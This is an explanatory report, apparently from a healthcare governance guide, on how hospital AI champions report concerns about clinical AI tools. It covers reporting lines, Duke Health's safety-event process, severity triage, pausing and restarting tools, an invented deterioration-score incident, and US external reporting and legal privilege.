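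A second line also protects against someone holding a report back. In a hypothetical example, a department manager and the hospital's AI office each pass on 80% of the concerns they receive. If reports go through the manager and then the office, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) reach the committee. If the champion can send each report through both separately, 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) arrive by at least one route. This assumes that the manager and the office hold back reports for unrelated reasons. If the same person runs both the department and the AI office, the figure returns to 80%, even with two reporting lines.

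### Who can act at the other end

A hospital should check what authority the governance committee has before setting up a reporting line to it. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox based on discussions with US health systems, found that some governance groups could veto a tool, while others could only make recommendations. The final decision might rest with a central group, senior executives or whoever paid for the tool. If the department paid for the tool, both of the champion's reporting lines may lead back to the department.

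Some governance groups also do most of their work before a tool goes live. Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan Health, where a workgroup sorts proposals and five sub-groups each assess a tool using 12 questions. In March 2026, the health system was still working out criteria for overseeing tools after launch. A champion's report could easily get lost in a process designed to review proposals.

Ganesh and colleagues give the fullest picture of how such arrangements develop. Between March 2024 and March 2025, they interviewed 22 people, half in the US and half in the UK, from 15 institutions. Eight were radiologists and eight were radiation oncologists, a label that in this study also covers medical physicists and clinical scientists. The others were three researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator. The study examined how top-down rules, such as device regulation and professional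 guidance, fit with the bottom-up arrangements hospital staff make for themselves.

Hospital AI committees tended to form from the bottom up, starting with a few motivated clinicians. Many did the work unpaid, and some were temporary staff such as medical students and residents. They worked in steep hierarchies, had to justify their role and depended on support from senior people. Some physicists said hospitals overlooked them when introducing AI, although they were responsible for quality assurance. A champion with a formal reporting line to the committee could also be overlooked if everyone on it outranks her.

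Participants wanted more direction from the top but disagreed about how much. They commonly complained that too many bodies were issuing guidance, and asked for a more streamlined approach. They also wanted checks suited to their own patients, which a national body can't easily provide. In England, national funding paid for AI tools, and each hospital then worked out for itself how to adopt and govern them.

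Participants didn't agree on who should monitor a tool after launch. Some said the department should, and others wanted a central body such as the NHS or an independent third party. The most rigorous committees did it themselves. Other committees relied on "clinical champions", or on the people who had wanted to buy the tool, to monitor it and report back. This is close to the reporting line a hospital needs, except that the person reporting on a tool may be the one who wanted to buy it. One British participant said initial approval took so much work that monitoring after launch became an afterthought.

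Committees also differed in how willing they were to refuse a tool. Some required tools to clear several hurdles. A US radiation oncologist's committee preferred to ask for better documentation rather than refuse, partly because it worried that if it said no too forcefully, "people are gonna find ways to go around it". Champions face a similar risk, because a department that expects every report to lead to a ban will discourage reports.

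The study can't show which arrangement finds more problems. All but one of the US participants worked at academic medical centres, and no IT staff took part. One researcher coded the interviews, and colleagues reviewed a sample.

UCI Health in California and CommonSpirit have different kinds of committee. UCI Health's chief medical information officer (CMIO), the physician in charge of clinical software, leads its AI governance committee. Its other members include the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders. The CMIO, Deepti Pandita, said that everyone who will use, implement, maintain or govern a tool "has a seat at the table", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*

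Such a committee is easy for a clinician to reach, but it mixes the people who run a tool with the people who judge it. Pandita's team is also building the hospital's own language model, initially to help with long hospital stays. If a champion found a fault in that model, her report would go to a committee led by Pandita, whose team built it. Pandita may well be eager to correct the fault, but a nurse deciding whether to report it can't know that.

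CommonSpirit's governance committee is further from the bedside and has shown that it can reject a vendor. During contract talks, the health system dropped an ambient scribe vendor that couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. But CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools across 150 hospitals, so hardly any champion could expect a seat on the committee, and few members will know a given champion's ward. The American Hospital Association's account includes no example of the committee acting on a clinician's report about a tool in use.

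### Four ways to draw the lines

The table compares what would usually happen under each of four structures. A hospital can change any of these defaults, and should change some of them.

| Structure | Who appraises the champion | Who pays for her time | Who sees a report first | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department manager, with a secondary line to the committee | Manager | Department | Manager | Manager |
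| Champion with a committee seat | Manager | Department, unless the committee has a budget | Committee chair, when setting the agenda | Chair, or a manager who rosters her to work on meeting days |
| CMIO or AI governance office | CMIO or head of the office | Central budget | The office | The office |
| Department line, with a direct route for urgent concerns | Manager | Department or central budget | Manager for routine concerns, a senior person on call for urgent ones | Manager for routine concerns only |

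A champion can report primarily to her department manager and secondarily to the committee, shown on the organization chart as a solid line and a dotted line. Many departments already have a quality post that works roughly like this. At the University of Wisconsin Department of Anesthesiology (2022), a vice chair for quality reviews the department's quality work every year and liaises with the health system's CMIO. Washington University Department of Medicine's *Vice Chairs of Safety, Quality, and Operations* tells staff to take safety issues to a patient safety officer in their own division.

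Such posts are close to the work, so problems can be fixed quickly. The radiation oncology department in *Parallel perspectives for building sustainable safety initiatives* reviewed how it responded to incidents and then hired its own quality and safety officer. She sits on the department's operations team, so what she learns from incidents can shape daily work as well as new projects. But the Wisconsin vice chair serves at the discretion of the department chair. An AI champion on the same terms could lose the role after one unwelcome report, and the dotted line to the committee wouldn't protect her.

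**Champion with a committee seat.** The champion is a member of the committee, but her main reporting line still runs to her department. She can describe a problem in her own words, answer questions and hear why the committee decided as it did. The British radiology board includes radiographers and doctors from emergency and acute medicine as well as radiologists, managers and IT staff, so people who deal with the consequences of an AI result can raise those consequences in the meeting.

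A committee doesn't have enough seats for every champion, though. A hospital with 20 wards and five champions on each has 100, and a US medical physicist told Ganesh and colleagues that even a few extra kinds of member might make a committee less efficient. One seat that rotates among the champions is more realistic. Whoever holds it should be able to put any champion's report on the agenda, but shouldn't vote on a tool they have reported on or help to run.

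**CMIO or AI governance office.** The champion's solid line runs to a central office, and the department manager gets the dotted line. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends a chief health AI officer to vet a hospital's AI tools, run them and monitor their performance. It also recommends that someone check that clinicians use the tools properly, much as clinical pharmacists check the use of drugs on the wards. Champions could do some of this checking for the AI office.

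The best precedent is the physician quality officers at UMass Memorial Medical Center, who work with doctors on quality projects and report to the chief quality officer. According to HealthLeaders, a trade magazine, departments resisted at first because their leaders would have less control over the officers. Two years later, all the department chairs agreed at a quality meeting that the new arrangement was much better than the old one. This is the hospital's own account, and a chair might hesitate to criticise the programme at such a meeting, but it suggests that departments can get used to a clinician who reports to someone outside the department.

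Reporting to a central office protects the champion from her manager but not from the office itself. If the CMIO's staff installed the tool, they may be slow to pass on a report that they installed it badly. Colleagues may also come to see a champion paid by a central office as an inspector and stop telling her about their own misreadings.

The champion reports to the department manager but can take urgent concerns directly to someone who can pause the tool that day. Infection control has long needed a similar route, because hospitals can't wait for a meeting to respond to an outbreak. The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper*, from four US infectious disease and infection control societies, recommends that infection prevention programmes report directly to an executive who will support them promptly, or have regular access to one. It notes that no national standard specifies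 where else they should report, and that hospitals have them report to quality, nursing or physician leadership.

This structure keeps daily work with the manager and takes little to set up, but it can miss small problems that build up slowly. A single misread score may not seem urgent, so a manager could hold back 30 of them without breaking any rule. Automatically copying every routine report to the issue repository would let the AI governance office see the pattern.

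With that change, the fourth structure is the best starting point for most hospitals. If the department head is the tool's clinical owner or has a financial interest in it, the hospital should choose the central office instead. If the central office runs the tool, the safety department is a better choice for the champion's main reporting line.

### Keeping deployment and oversight apart

Joyce and colleagues' March 2026 white paper for Duke-Margolis recommends that one team put each tool into use and a separate team oversee that work, with no members in common "if possible". The argument for separating them is the same as the argument against relying on a tool's promoter to report its faults.

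The paper uses "business owner or champion" to mean the clinical owner, whom it puts on the deployment team. A hospital that mistakenly applied this wording to its reporting champions could put them on the team they are supposed to report on.

Whether a champion who deals with both teams breaks the advice depends on what she does for each:

- If she uses the tool, belongs to neither team and sends reports to both, the teams still have no member in common.
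- If she belongs to the deployment team and reports to the oversight team, the advice holds on paper, but she is reporting on her own team's work. Her ward needs a second person who can report.
- If she helps to run a tool and also votes on whether it should continue, she breaks the advice.
- If she helps to run one tool and oversees an unrelated one, she probably doesn't break it, because the advice concerns the teams for each deployment. She may still go easy on colleagues who will later judge her own tool.

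A hospital can therefore have both dual reporting and separate teams, provided the champion gives evidence to the oversight team and leaves the decision to others.

One argument against strict separation is that the people who run a tool know the most about it, and an oversight team without them may misunderstand a fault or demand an impossible fix. The frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed recommend involving all parties, including developers, in deployment, monitoring and evaluation. UCI Health follows a similar principle. Small hospitals may be unable to separate the roles, since Parker and colleagues found that some health systems have governance teams of only one to three people.

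Duke Health's procedure for safety events is a good compromise because it draws on what a tool's owners know but has someone else record what went wrong. When someone flags an event as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team examine it with the tool's clinical and model owners. The reviewer records the cause and severity, and the owners carry out the remedy. The AMA describes a looser division, in which a working group usually oversees the launch and the governance group provides longer-term oversight.

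The Duke-Margolis advice comes from a workshop and conversations with health systems, and one of its three authors works on AI governance at Duke Health. Nobody has tested whether hospitals with separate teams find more faults. Still, separating the teams takes little extra effort in a large hospital, and the conflict it avoids is enough to justify it.

### Keeping the route independent

In England's National Health Service (NHS), two mandatory standards cover the safety of digital health products, one for the manufacturer and one for the organisation that deploys the product. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must assess each product under both. In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) write from their own experience that these officers often have to challenge senior decision makers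 at sensitive moments, such as a purchase, and must stay independent, as data protection officers do.

Oskrochi and colleagues also sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many products had the two required assessments. Among 9,292 deployments with usable data, only 17.3% had both and about 70% had neither. The study didn't establish why, and its figures include old systems and organisations that kept poor records. Even so, a legal duty and a named officer were clearly not enough to ensure that the assessments were done. They call for more officers with dedicated time, and for better training than the usual 9 to 12 hours, much of it self-led online.

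An AI champion has less authority than a clinical safety officer, so the hospital has to build her independence into the reporting arrangements. The most useful protection is a record of her reports that nobody can edit or delete. Her manager and the AI governance office should receive it at the same time, and either can add comments, so a manager who disagrees has to say so in writing.

EU data protection law forbids employers from dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job. A hospital could give champions milder protection by letting a manager end an appointment early only if the manager gives written reasons and someone outside the department agrees.

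Funding and appraisal can come from different sources. *Bridging Leadership Roles in Quality and Patient Safety* describes quality leaders in residency training at six US academic medical centres. They answer to the official in charge of that training, and several also report directly or indirectly to the chief medical or quality officer. Funding comes through the health system at some centres and the dean's office at others. An AI champion's manager could likewise appraise her clinical work while a central budget pays for her reporting hours.

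For the champion's appraisal, someone outside the department should comment on the quality of her reports, but nobody should count them. A low count could mean that the ward is safe or that problems are going unreported, and a target would encourage trivial reports.

### The trouble with two bosses

Infection control link nurses have had a version of dual reporting since the 1980s. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals* (Dekker, Jongerden and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 publications about them. In the only randomised trial, link nurses at a Hong Kong hospital taught colleagues how to care for urinary catheters. Five weeks later, incorrect practice had fallen from 63% to 36% on their wards and from 68% to 48% on the comparison wards. A controlled study in eight German hospitals found no reduction in infections.

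The review found no robust evidence that link nurses are effective, and most of the positive results came from single hospitals over short periods. The studies also did not compare one reporting line with two. They are more useful for showing what goes wrong.

Conflicting priorities are the most common problem. Heavy workloads and low staffing left link nurses too little time for the role, and two of the reviewed papers described programmes that had stopped because of practical difficulties. One nurse in Chongqing said she had to finish her main duties before she had energy for infection control. When the two bosses want different things, the one who needs help with immediate patient care will usually get priority.

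After an outbreak, one Dutch hospital appointed only eight link nurses, released them from ward work for eight hours a week and compensated their departments. A manager who gets money for cover has less reason to cancel a champion's hours. Central payment may also be good value. A Canadian study estimated that a link nurse programme cost $490 per bed, compared with $596 for extra infection control specialists, though the estimate left out some important costs.

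Unclear authority is the next problem. New link nurses in Chongqing felt embarrassed about correcting colleagues, who sometimes doubted their competence. Support from leaders helped. The review also found that some doctors didn't accept the role. An AI champion will have the same trouble unless someone has told the consultants what she may ask them.

A written role description helps to some extent. In *Development of blueprint materials*, Dekker, Vis and colleagues (2026) worked with infection control staff, link nurses and others from ten Dutch hospitals to write one for link nurses, along with a training guide and advice on establishing the role. Some hospitals used the description to win support from managers and agree expectations with individual link nurses. Others adapted it or waited until the whole project was finished to use it.

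The Dutch project also showed that a person's two bosses may tell each other little. Infection control staff discussed giving managers feedback on how individual link nurses took part. One agreed in principle but said "it just doesn't fit with our culture". If an AI office is equally reluctant to give feedback, the manager will appraise the champion without knowing whether her reports were any good.

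Sometimes neither boss acts. One Chongqing nurse's department switched to a hand sanitiser that didn't fit the holders at the ends of the beds, so staff moved it to the bedside tables, where they used it much less. The nurse listed this among the problems that staff may identify but can't necessarily solve. A champion with two reporting lines could easily end up in the same position, with each boss assuming that the other will deal with the problem. Every type of concern therefore needs one named person who must reply.

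Duplicate reporting is the easiest problem to prevent. A champion should write one record of each concern for both her manager and the governance committee. Suppose she has two hours a week and spends 90 minutes writing up six concerns. If her manager then wants a separate 10-minute summary of each, she will run over her time and start leaving concerns out. Duke Health avoids a second system for safety events by adding an AI flag to its existing report form.

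If a ward has a nurse champion who reports to nursing leaders and a physician champion who reports to medical leaders, each group of leaders may hear only part of the ward's feedback. The infection control societies recommend aligned reporting lines for the two people who lead a programme, and the same should apply to a pair of champions.

### A model one-page charter

The charter below is for a ward that uses the fourth structure. No hospital has tested it, and its time limits are judgement calls that a small hospital may need to relax. The charter leaves out severity levels and legal privilege, which belong in the procedure for handling reports.

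The rule for disagreements is the hardest part to write. Suppose the surgical ward's manager wants to keep using the deterioration score to skip 2 a.m. reviews, because one doctor covers three wards at night, but the AI governance office wants the practice to stop. Letting the manager carry on until the committee meets would be wrong, but withdrawing a tool can also harm patients if staff depend on it. Joyce and colleagues advise preparing a substitute workflow before launch in case a tool goes offline. The charter makes this workflow the temporary arrangement when people disagree about safety. On the surgical ward, the doctor would do the planned reviews, and the manager could ask for more night cover.

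**AI champion reporting charter**

| Concern | Where the champion sends it | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient is in danger now | Clinician in charge, then the AI on-call number | Immediately; the on-call lead answers within 15 minutes | Clinician in charge for the patient; on-call lead for pausing the tool |
| Harm or a near miss that may involve AI | Safety reporting system, with the AI flag | Same shift; the safety department replies within one working day | Safety department for the investigation; committee for the tool's future |
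| Wrong output or broken data feed, with no known harm | Technical owner | Same shift; reply within two working days | Technical owner for repairs; committee for any change to the approved use |
| Misreading, workaround or unapproved use | Department manager | Within one working day; reply within five | Manager for ward practice; committee for any change to the approved use |
| Nuisance or poor fit with the work | Issue repository | Within a week; reply within ten working days | Clinical owner |
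| Lack of staff, time or training | Department manager | Within a week; reply within ten working days | Manager |

1. The champion writes one record. The department manager and the AI governance office receive it at the same time, and neither can edit, delay or delete it. Patient details stay in the safety reporting system.
2. The champion decides whether a concern is urgent. Nobody will penalise her for an urgent call made in good faith that turns out to be a false alarm.
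3. The manager appraises her clinical work, and the AI governance office comments on her reports. A central budget pays the department for her reporting hours.
4. She doesn't belong to the deployment team for any tool she reports on, and doesn't vote on that tool's future.
5. The manager can end her appointment early only with written reasons and the agreement of the chief nursing or medical officer.
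6. If the manager and the AI governance office disagree about safety, the ward uses the substitute workflow until the committee chair decides, within two working days. If they disagree about anything else, current practice continues until the next committee meeting.
7. The manager, the office or the champion can appeal to the chief medical officer, who replies in writing within five working days. The chair's decision stands in the meantime.
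8. Nobody decides a dispute about a tool that they own, chose or helped to launch. The chair's deputy or the chief nursing officer takes their place.

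## From a reported concern to a decision

After a champion files a report, someone at the hospital has to judge how serious the concern is, find out what the tool did, choose a remedy and tell the people involved. Few hospitals have published how they do this for AI. One of the more detailed accounts comes from Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms.

### Duke Health's framework

Duke handles AI events through its existing safety reporting system. The report form has an AI flag, which the reporter ticks if an AI tool may have played a part. Reporters are typically users of the tool or patient relations staff. The flag was new in March 2026, when Nicoleta Economou, director of Duke's AI governance programme, described it at an event that Healthcare Innovation covered.

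Joyce and colleagues set out what happens before and after someone ticks it:

1. Duke names a clinical owner and a model owner (its version of a technical owner) for every tool, and trains users on the tool's known risks and how to report them.
2. When a report carries the flag, an AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary safety review, alongside the two owners.
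3. The clinical reviewer records the details, severity, root cause and remedy. She also records the potential for harm, even if staff prevented the harm or none occurred.
4. The two owners carry out the remedy.
5. Severe events go quickly to the leaders of AI governance.

Staff can send other concerns, including unfair results, to an issues inbox, and these go into the issue repository. The clinical reviewer also enters safety events there, so the governance team can see a tool's minor problems and near misses in one place.

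Duke builds trend dashboards from these reports and sends them to the AI governance, patient safety and quality committees. The dashboards show issues, safety events and high-severity events by tool, location and severity (harm, mitigated harm or near miss). Duke normalises the counts, which matters because a popular tool will attract more reports. In a hypothetical example, a scribe with 12 reports in 60,000 uses has 0.2 reports per 1,000 uses, while a risk score with 4 reports in 2,000 uses has 2 per 1,000 and deserves attention first.

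Economou said the reviewers work with the people accountable for a tool but "make their own determination". Duke hasn't published how many events staff have flagged, how long reviews take or whether it has stopped using any tool as a result, so other hospitals that copied this sensible plan wouldn't know how well it has worked.

### What a flag misses

MedStar Health has a similar option in its own reporting system. Raj Ratwani called this method "a weak solution" because staff may not link a problem to AI, but he still wanted some immediate way to report. MedStar is working towards repeated tests of its AI tools, modelled on the Leapfrog evaluation. In that evaluation, hospitals check whether their prescribing software catches planted errors.

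A flag could miss most of the harmful events that AI contributes to, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI tools contribute to 40 harmful events a year at one hospital. Staff report half of them, roughly the share that hospitals captured in the federal study of Medicare patients, and recognise AI's part in 30% of the events they report. The flag then picks up 6 of the 40.

A champion could check her ward's unflagged safety reports against the list of AI tools. If champions recognised AI's part in half of the other 14 reported events, the number identified would rise from 6 to 13. At three minutes per report, a champion whose ward files ten a month would spend about half an hour a month reading them. She could learn about the 20 unreported events only by talking to colleagues.

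The safety department could automate part of this job by attaching to each report a list of the AI outputs that staff saw for that patient in the previous day. But a deterioration score is calculated for every inpatient, so it would appear on nearly every list, even when the report is about a patient who slipped on a wet floor. Someone who knows the ward would still have to judge whether the score affected anything.

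### Sorting by severity and recurrence

Duke's three severity grades leave out a kind of report that champions will often make. UCOP Risk Services' *UC Patient Safety Evaluation System & Patient Safety Organization Reporting* (2026), a guide for the University of California's health system, includes "unsafe conditions", meaning circumstances that make a safety event more likely. If a maternity unit relies on a sepsis score approved only for other wards, that is an unsafe condition even if no one has been harmed.

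The four suggested levels below combine both schemes with the time limits in the model charter. No hospital has tested them.

| Level | What it covers | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe | Death, serious harm, or a patient in danger now | AI on-call lead within 15 minutes if the danger continues; committee chair the same day |
| 2. Harm | Lesser harm, including harm that staff limited by stepping in | Safety department within one working day |
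| 3. Risk | A near miss or an unsafe condition | Safety department within one working day for a near miss; department manager within five for an unsafe condition |
| 4. Nuisance | Poor usability or fit, with no plausible route to harm | Clinical owner within ten working days |

Severity alone is a poor guide to ranking reports about AI. As Economou pointed out, a tool can repeat the same error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it, whereas a person's slip may happen once. A level 3 report should therefore move up to level 2 if a second ward describes the same pattern, if three similar reports arrive within 30 days, or if the fault lies in software that other wards use.

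A threshold of three reports is higher than it may sound because most events go unreported. The Swiss physicians in Schwappach and colleagues' survey formally reported about 30% of usability problems. At that rate, three reports of a misread score would imply about ten misreadings.

### Finding out what the tool did

The technical owner's first task is to save the evidence: the output as it appeared on the screen, the version of the tool, the data it used and the age of that data, and a log of who opened the result and when. The vendor may hold some logs, and some may be deleted after a few weeks. For tools that write text, the evidence must include the original draft, because the same request can produce a different answer the next day, and a correct answer then doesn't prove that the first one was right.

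The tool's version matters because an update can suddenly change how the tool behaves. If reports of a problem begin within days of an update, the technical owner should compare the old and new versions on the same past cases before anyone attributes the problem to staff carelessness.

The clinical reviewer then works out how the output affected care. She reads the record, talks to the staff involved and asks what they would have done without the tool. Her conclusion should distinguish between a software fault, a data fault, a misreading and a use the committee never approved, since each needs a different remedy and one event can involve several. Sometimes she will find that AI played no part, which is also worth recording so that the same suspicion doesn't come back in the next report.

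### Choosing a remedy

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain users | The output was correct, and interviews or observation show that staff misread or misused it | Department manager and clinical owner |
| Change the display | Several people misread the same part of the screen, and a trial with a few users shows that a new version helps | Clinical and technical owners |
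| Change the threshold | Pooled local cases, with missed cases and false alarms at the old and new settings | Committee |
| Restrict use | The problem is confined to certain patients, wards or steps in care | Committee, or its chair between meetings |
| Pause | A credible risk of serious harm before a full review could finish | AI on-call lead, at once |
| Withdraw | A confirmed fault that repairs haven't fixed, or more harm than benefit across pooled cases | Committee |

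Hospitals will be tempted to choose retraining too often because it is cheap and offends nobody in the project team. It suits cases where someone has misunderstood the tool, such as a nurse who doesn't know what a 2% risk means. It is much weaker when it only tells people to check more carefully. Ratwani, describing the simulation in which most physicians missed errors in AI-drafted messages, said that people "generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks". If several competent people have made the same mistake, the hospital should look at the display first.

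Joyce and colleagues also suggest removing access from users who seriously misuse a tool. A hospital should do this only when the misuse is deliberate, because if a nurse loses access after admitting a mistake, the rest of the ward will stop reporting problems.

A threshold change affects every patient, so a single bad case is not enough evidence to justify it. Suppose a lower sepsis threshold would catch 10 more cases a month but add 300 alerts. Staff would answer 30 extra alerts for each extra case, and some would start to ignore all alerts. The committee can't weigh that trade-off based on one ward's experience.

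According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a hospital that keeps using a poorly performing system, or doesn't install necessary updates, could breach its legal duty to provide safe equipment. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, argue that courts may use the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance to help decide what counts as reasonable care, and that a physician who is sued could cite it to place responsibility on the hospital. In such a case, a series of unanswered champion reports would reflect badly on the hospital.

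### Pausing a tool and starting it again

A pause needs less proof than a withdrawal because the hospital can reverse it. Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, H the number of patients it would harm before the review ends if it is real, and B the number of patients the tool would help in the same period. A pause is worthwhile if:

p × H > B

In a hypothetical case, a fault would harm four patients a week, and the tool helps one patient a week whom staff would otherwise miss. The hospital should pause the tool if the fault is more than 25% likely. If a fallback workflow would catch half of the patients the tool helps, the benefit lost by pausing drops to 0.5 patients a week, and the threshold drops to 12.5%. Nobody will know these numbers in the middle of the night, but a good fallback lets the on-call lead pause the tool on weaker evidence.

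For this reason the committee should refuse to approve a clinical tool that has no fallback plan. The plan should name the task that replaces the tool, who will do it and any extra staff they need. When the tool is switched off, the screen must say so, because staff may read a blank space as a low score. The plan should also assign someone to recheck patients whom the tool recently marked as low risk, because the fault may already have affected them.

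Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) distinguishes an immediate override, a suspension across a unit and a decision that the tool is safe to use again. The sensible holders of these powers are different people:

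- Any clinician can disregard an output for her own patient, without asking anyone.
- The AI on-call lead can pause the tool on one ward or throughout the hospital.
- The committee chair can restart it, once the technical owner has tested the repair and the clinical reviewer agrees.

The on-call lead must be a senior clinician who can reach someone able to switch the tool off at night. A twice-yearly drill in which one ward works without the tool for a few hours would show whether the phone number works and whether staff remember the fallback.

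### Telling the vendor and the person who reported

The hospital should report a suspected software fault to the vendor the same day, even if it isn't sure. The technical owner sends the version, the settings, the time and a description of the fault, leaving out patient details. They also ask whether other customers have reported the same thing, because the vendor may already have similar complaints that the hospital doesn't know about.

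Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to agree on a process for safety concerns with each vendor and to require clear notice of updates that could affect patients. Hospitals should get these commitments before signing the contract. Ratwani noted that vendors of electronic records typically have a hold-harmless clause, which leaves the liability with the hospital, and he sees the same happening with AI. A vendor that isn't liable for a fault has less reason to fix it quickly.

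The person who reported the problem needs two short replies. The first, sent within the time limit, names who is handling the report. The second gives the decision and the reason for it, even if the decision is to change nothing. The champion is usually the best person to deliver the second reply because she can explain a technical finding in terms the ward uses.

### The surgical ward's report, from Tuesday to the committee

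This continues the invented case in which a nurse and a doctor skipped a patient's planned 2 a.m. review because his deterioration score was low, and he later went to intensive care.

| Time | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 7:45 a.m. | The champion files the short record she made after the huddle and ticks the AI flag. The same thing could happen tonight, so she also phones the AI on-call lead | Planned reviews go ahead on every ward, whatever the score shows; the score stays on |
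| 9:30 a.m. | The safety department sorts the report | Level 1; it informs the committee chair and assigns a clinical reviewer from another department |
| 11 a.m. | The technical owner saves the logs. An update 24 days ago lets the score use vital signs up to six hours old; before that, it went blank after two hours | He notifies the vendor by 2 p.m. |
| 3 p.m. | The surgeon tells the patient's family that staff skipped a planned review | The hospital will share what it learns |
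| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | An analyst compares planned night reviews with the score's logs on all wards | The clinical reviewer checks the charts of 22 patients |
| 2 p.m. | The chair hears from the ward manager and the AI governance office | Pause the score from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. on every ward, starting tonight |
| 7:30 p.m. | The champion tells the nurse what the logs showed and what has changed | No disciplinary action against the nurse or the doctor |
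| Friday | The vendor restores the two-hour limit, and the technical owner tests it on 200 old records | Ready for the chair's approval |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The clinical reviewer agrees that the repair works | Restart at night; planned reviews still go ahead |
| Committee meeting, two weeks later | The committee reads the full review | Keep the score, with a new display, training and a new dashboard count |

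On Tuesday morning the on-call lead knew only that staff were using a low score to skip reviews. Requiring the reviews addressed that danger directly, while a full pause would have removed a tool that also prompts extra reviews. The ward manager objected because one doctor covers three wards at night. Under the charter, the planned reviews continued until the chair could decide.

The logs showed that doctors across the hospital had skipped 31 of 412 planned night reviews since the update. In 22 of those 31 cases, someone had opened a low score in the half hour before. Fourteen of the 22 were on the surgical ward, where staff had remembered three, and the other eight were on three wards that had reported nothing. One of the 22 patients was the man in intensive care. Two others were treated late but recovered fully, and the reviewer found no harm to the remaining 19.

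These figures also provided an answer to the manager. Doing the 22 reviews would have added fewer than one review a night across the four wards, though the surgical ward would have had most of them. The chair sided with the AI governance office and asked the chief medical officer to look at night cover.

The chair paused the score because insisting on planned reviews couldn't protect patients who had none planned. If one of these patients got worse after their last vital signs were taken, the score could stay low for hours and nobody would come. The pause covered only nights because nurses on these wards take vital signs often enough during the day that the fault rarely matters. During the pause, the wards went back to their old paper early-warning chart, with vital signs taken every four hours, or every two hours for patients in their first night after surgery.

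The update didn't explain all 22 cases. In 15, the score used vital signs more than two hours old, but in the other seven the vital signs were recent and staff still skipped the review. The committee therefore had to address the habit of skipping reviews as well as the software. It removed the words "low risk" from the screen, added the age of the vital signs, and had the clinical owner retrain night staff, including doctors. It also added a monthly count of planned reviews skipped after a low score. It didn't change the threshold because it had no evidence that the score performed badly with recent data.

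Nobody recorded the patient's vital signs between 10:10 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., so the reviewer wrote that she couldn't tell when he became ill. She also wrote that the skipped 2 a.m. review may have delayed his treatment by up to four and a half hours. Nobody could say whether that review would have kept him out of intensive care.

### Reporting outside the hospital

If a hospital doesn't share its findings, other hospitals have to discover the same fault themselves. US hospitals have three main places to report outside the hospital besides the vendor, and they can report one event to all three.

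A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) collects reports from many healthcare providers and sends back analyses. According to HHS, AHRQ lists these organisations under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The University of California sends its closed incident reports to a PSO every quarter, which is often enough to help find slow patterns but too slow to warn about an update released last week.

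If the tool is a regulated medical device, the FDA's reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, applies. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer within the same period, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Reports of malfunctions without such harm are voluntary. The safety department would need to find out on Tuesday whether the deterioration score is a regulated device, because a move to intensive care could well count as a serious injury. Many AI tools aren't regulated devices, which Palmieri and colleagues attribute partly to the FDA's decision to focus enforcement on AI that works without a physician's involvement.

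The newest route, ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, accepts reports about any AI tool used in care. The network is free and confidential and has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI (2026) announced its extension to AI on 25 August 2026. ECRI sorts and investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it sends a hazard report to those concerned, including manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. Clinicians can send reports themselves, including about errors they caught before any harm. According to Schabacker, the network had begun to receive AI reports by November. He also said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

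With the August announcement, ECRI released a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents had encountered ambient scribes more often than any other tool (37%).

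These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI tools make mistakes, and people who had seen a problem may have been more likely to respond. The most useful finding is that 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an error, even though most respondents have jobs that involve knowing about errors. A champion's reports would give them some evidence to judge from.

Hospitals can also pool experience through automatic data collection. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that collects results from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and shows each hospital how its own tools perform. Joyce and colleagues point out that such a registry can reveal a broad trend sooner than one hospital could detect it, though it covers only some kinds of tool.

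### How the route affects legal privilege

In the United States, a patient who sues a hospital can usually demand relevant documents from it before trial. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes "patient safety work product" privileged, so a court generally can't order the hospital to hand it over. Congress wanted staff to examine errors without adding to the hospital's liability. Whether a document qualifies depends largely on why the hospital created it and where it went.

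The Act protects material that a provider prepares for reporting to a PSO and does report, material that a PSO develops, and material that shows the deliberations or analysis of the provider's patient safety evaluation system. That system is the provider's internal process for handling reports to a PSO. The Act doesn't protect medical records or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from the system. Sending a copy of an unprotected document to a PSO doesn't make it privileged.

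Two recent rulings suggest that a champion's first record of a concern could be disclosed in a lawsuit. In the Supreme Court of Kentucky's *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), a patient had broken her hip in a hospital fall. The hospital wanted to withhold an 8-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page root cause analysis, both of which it had sent to a patient safety organization (PSO). The court protected the whole analysis, including the facts in it, but ordered the release of the incident report because state rules already required hospitals to track incidents.

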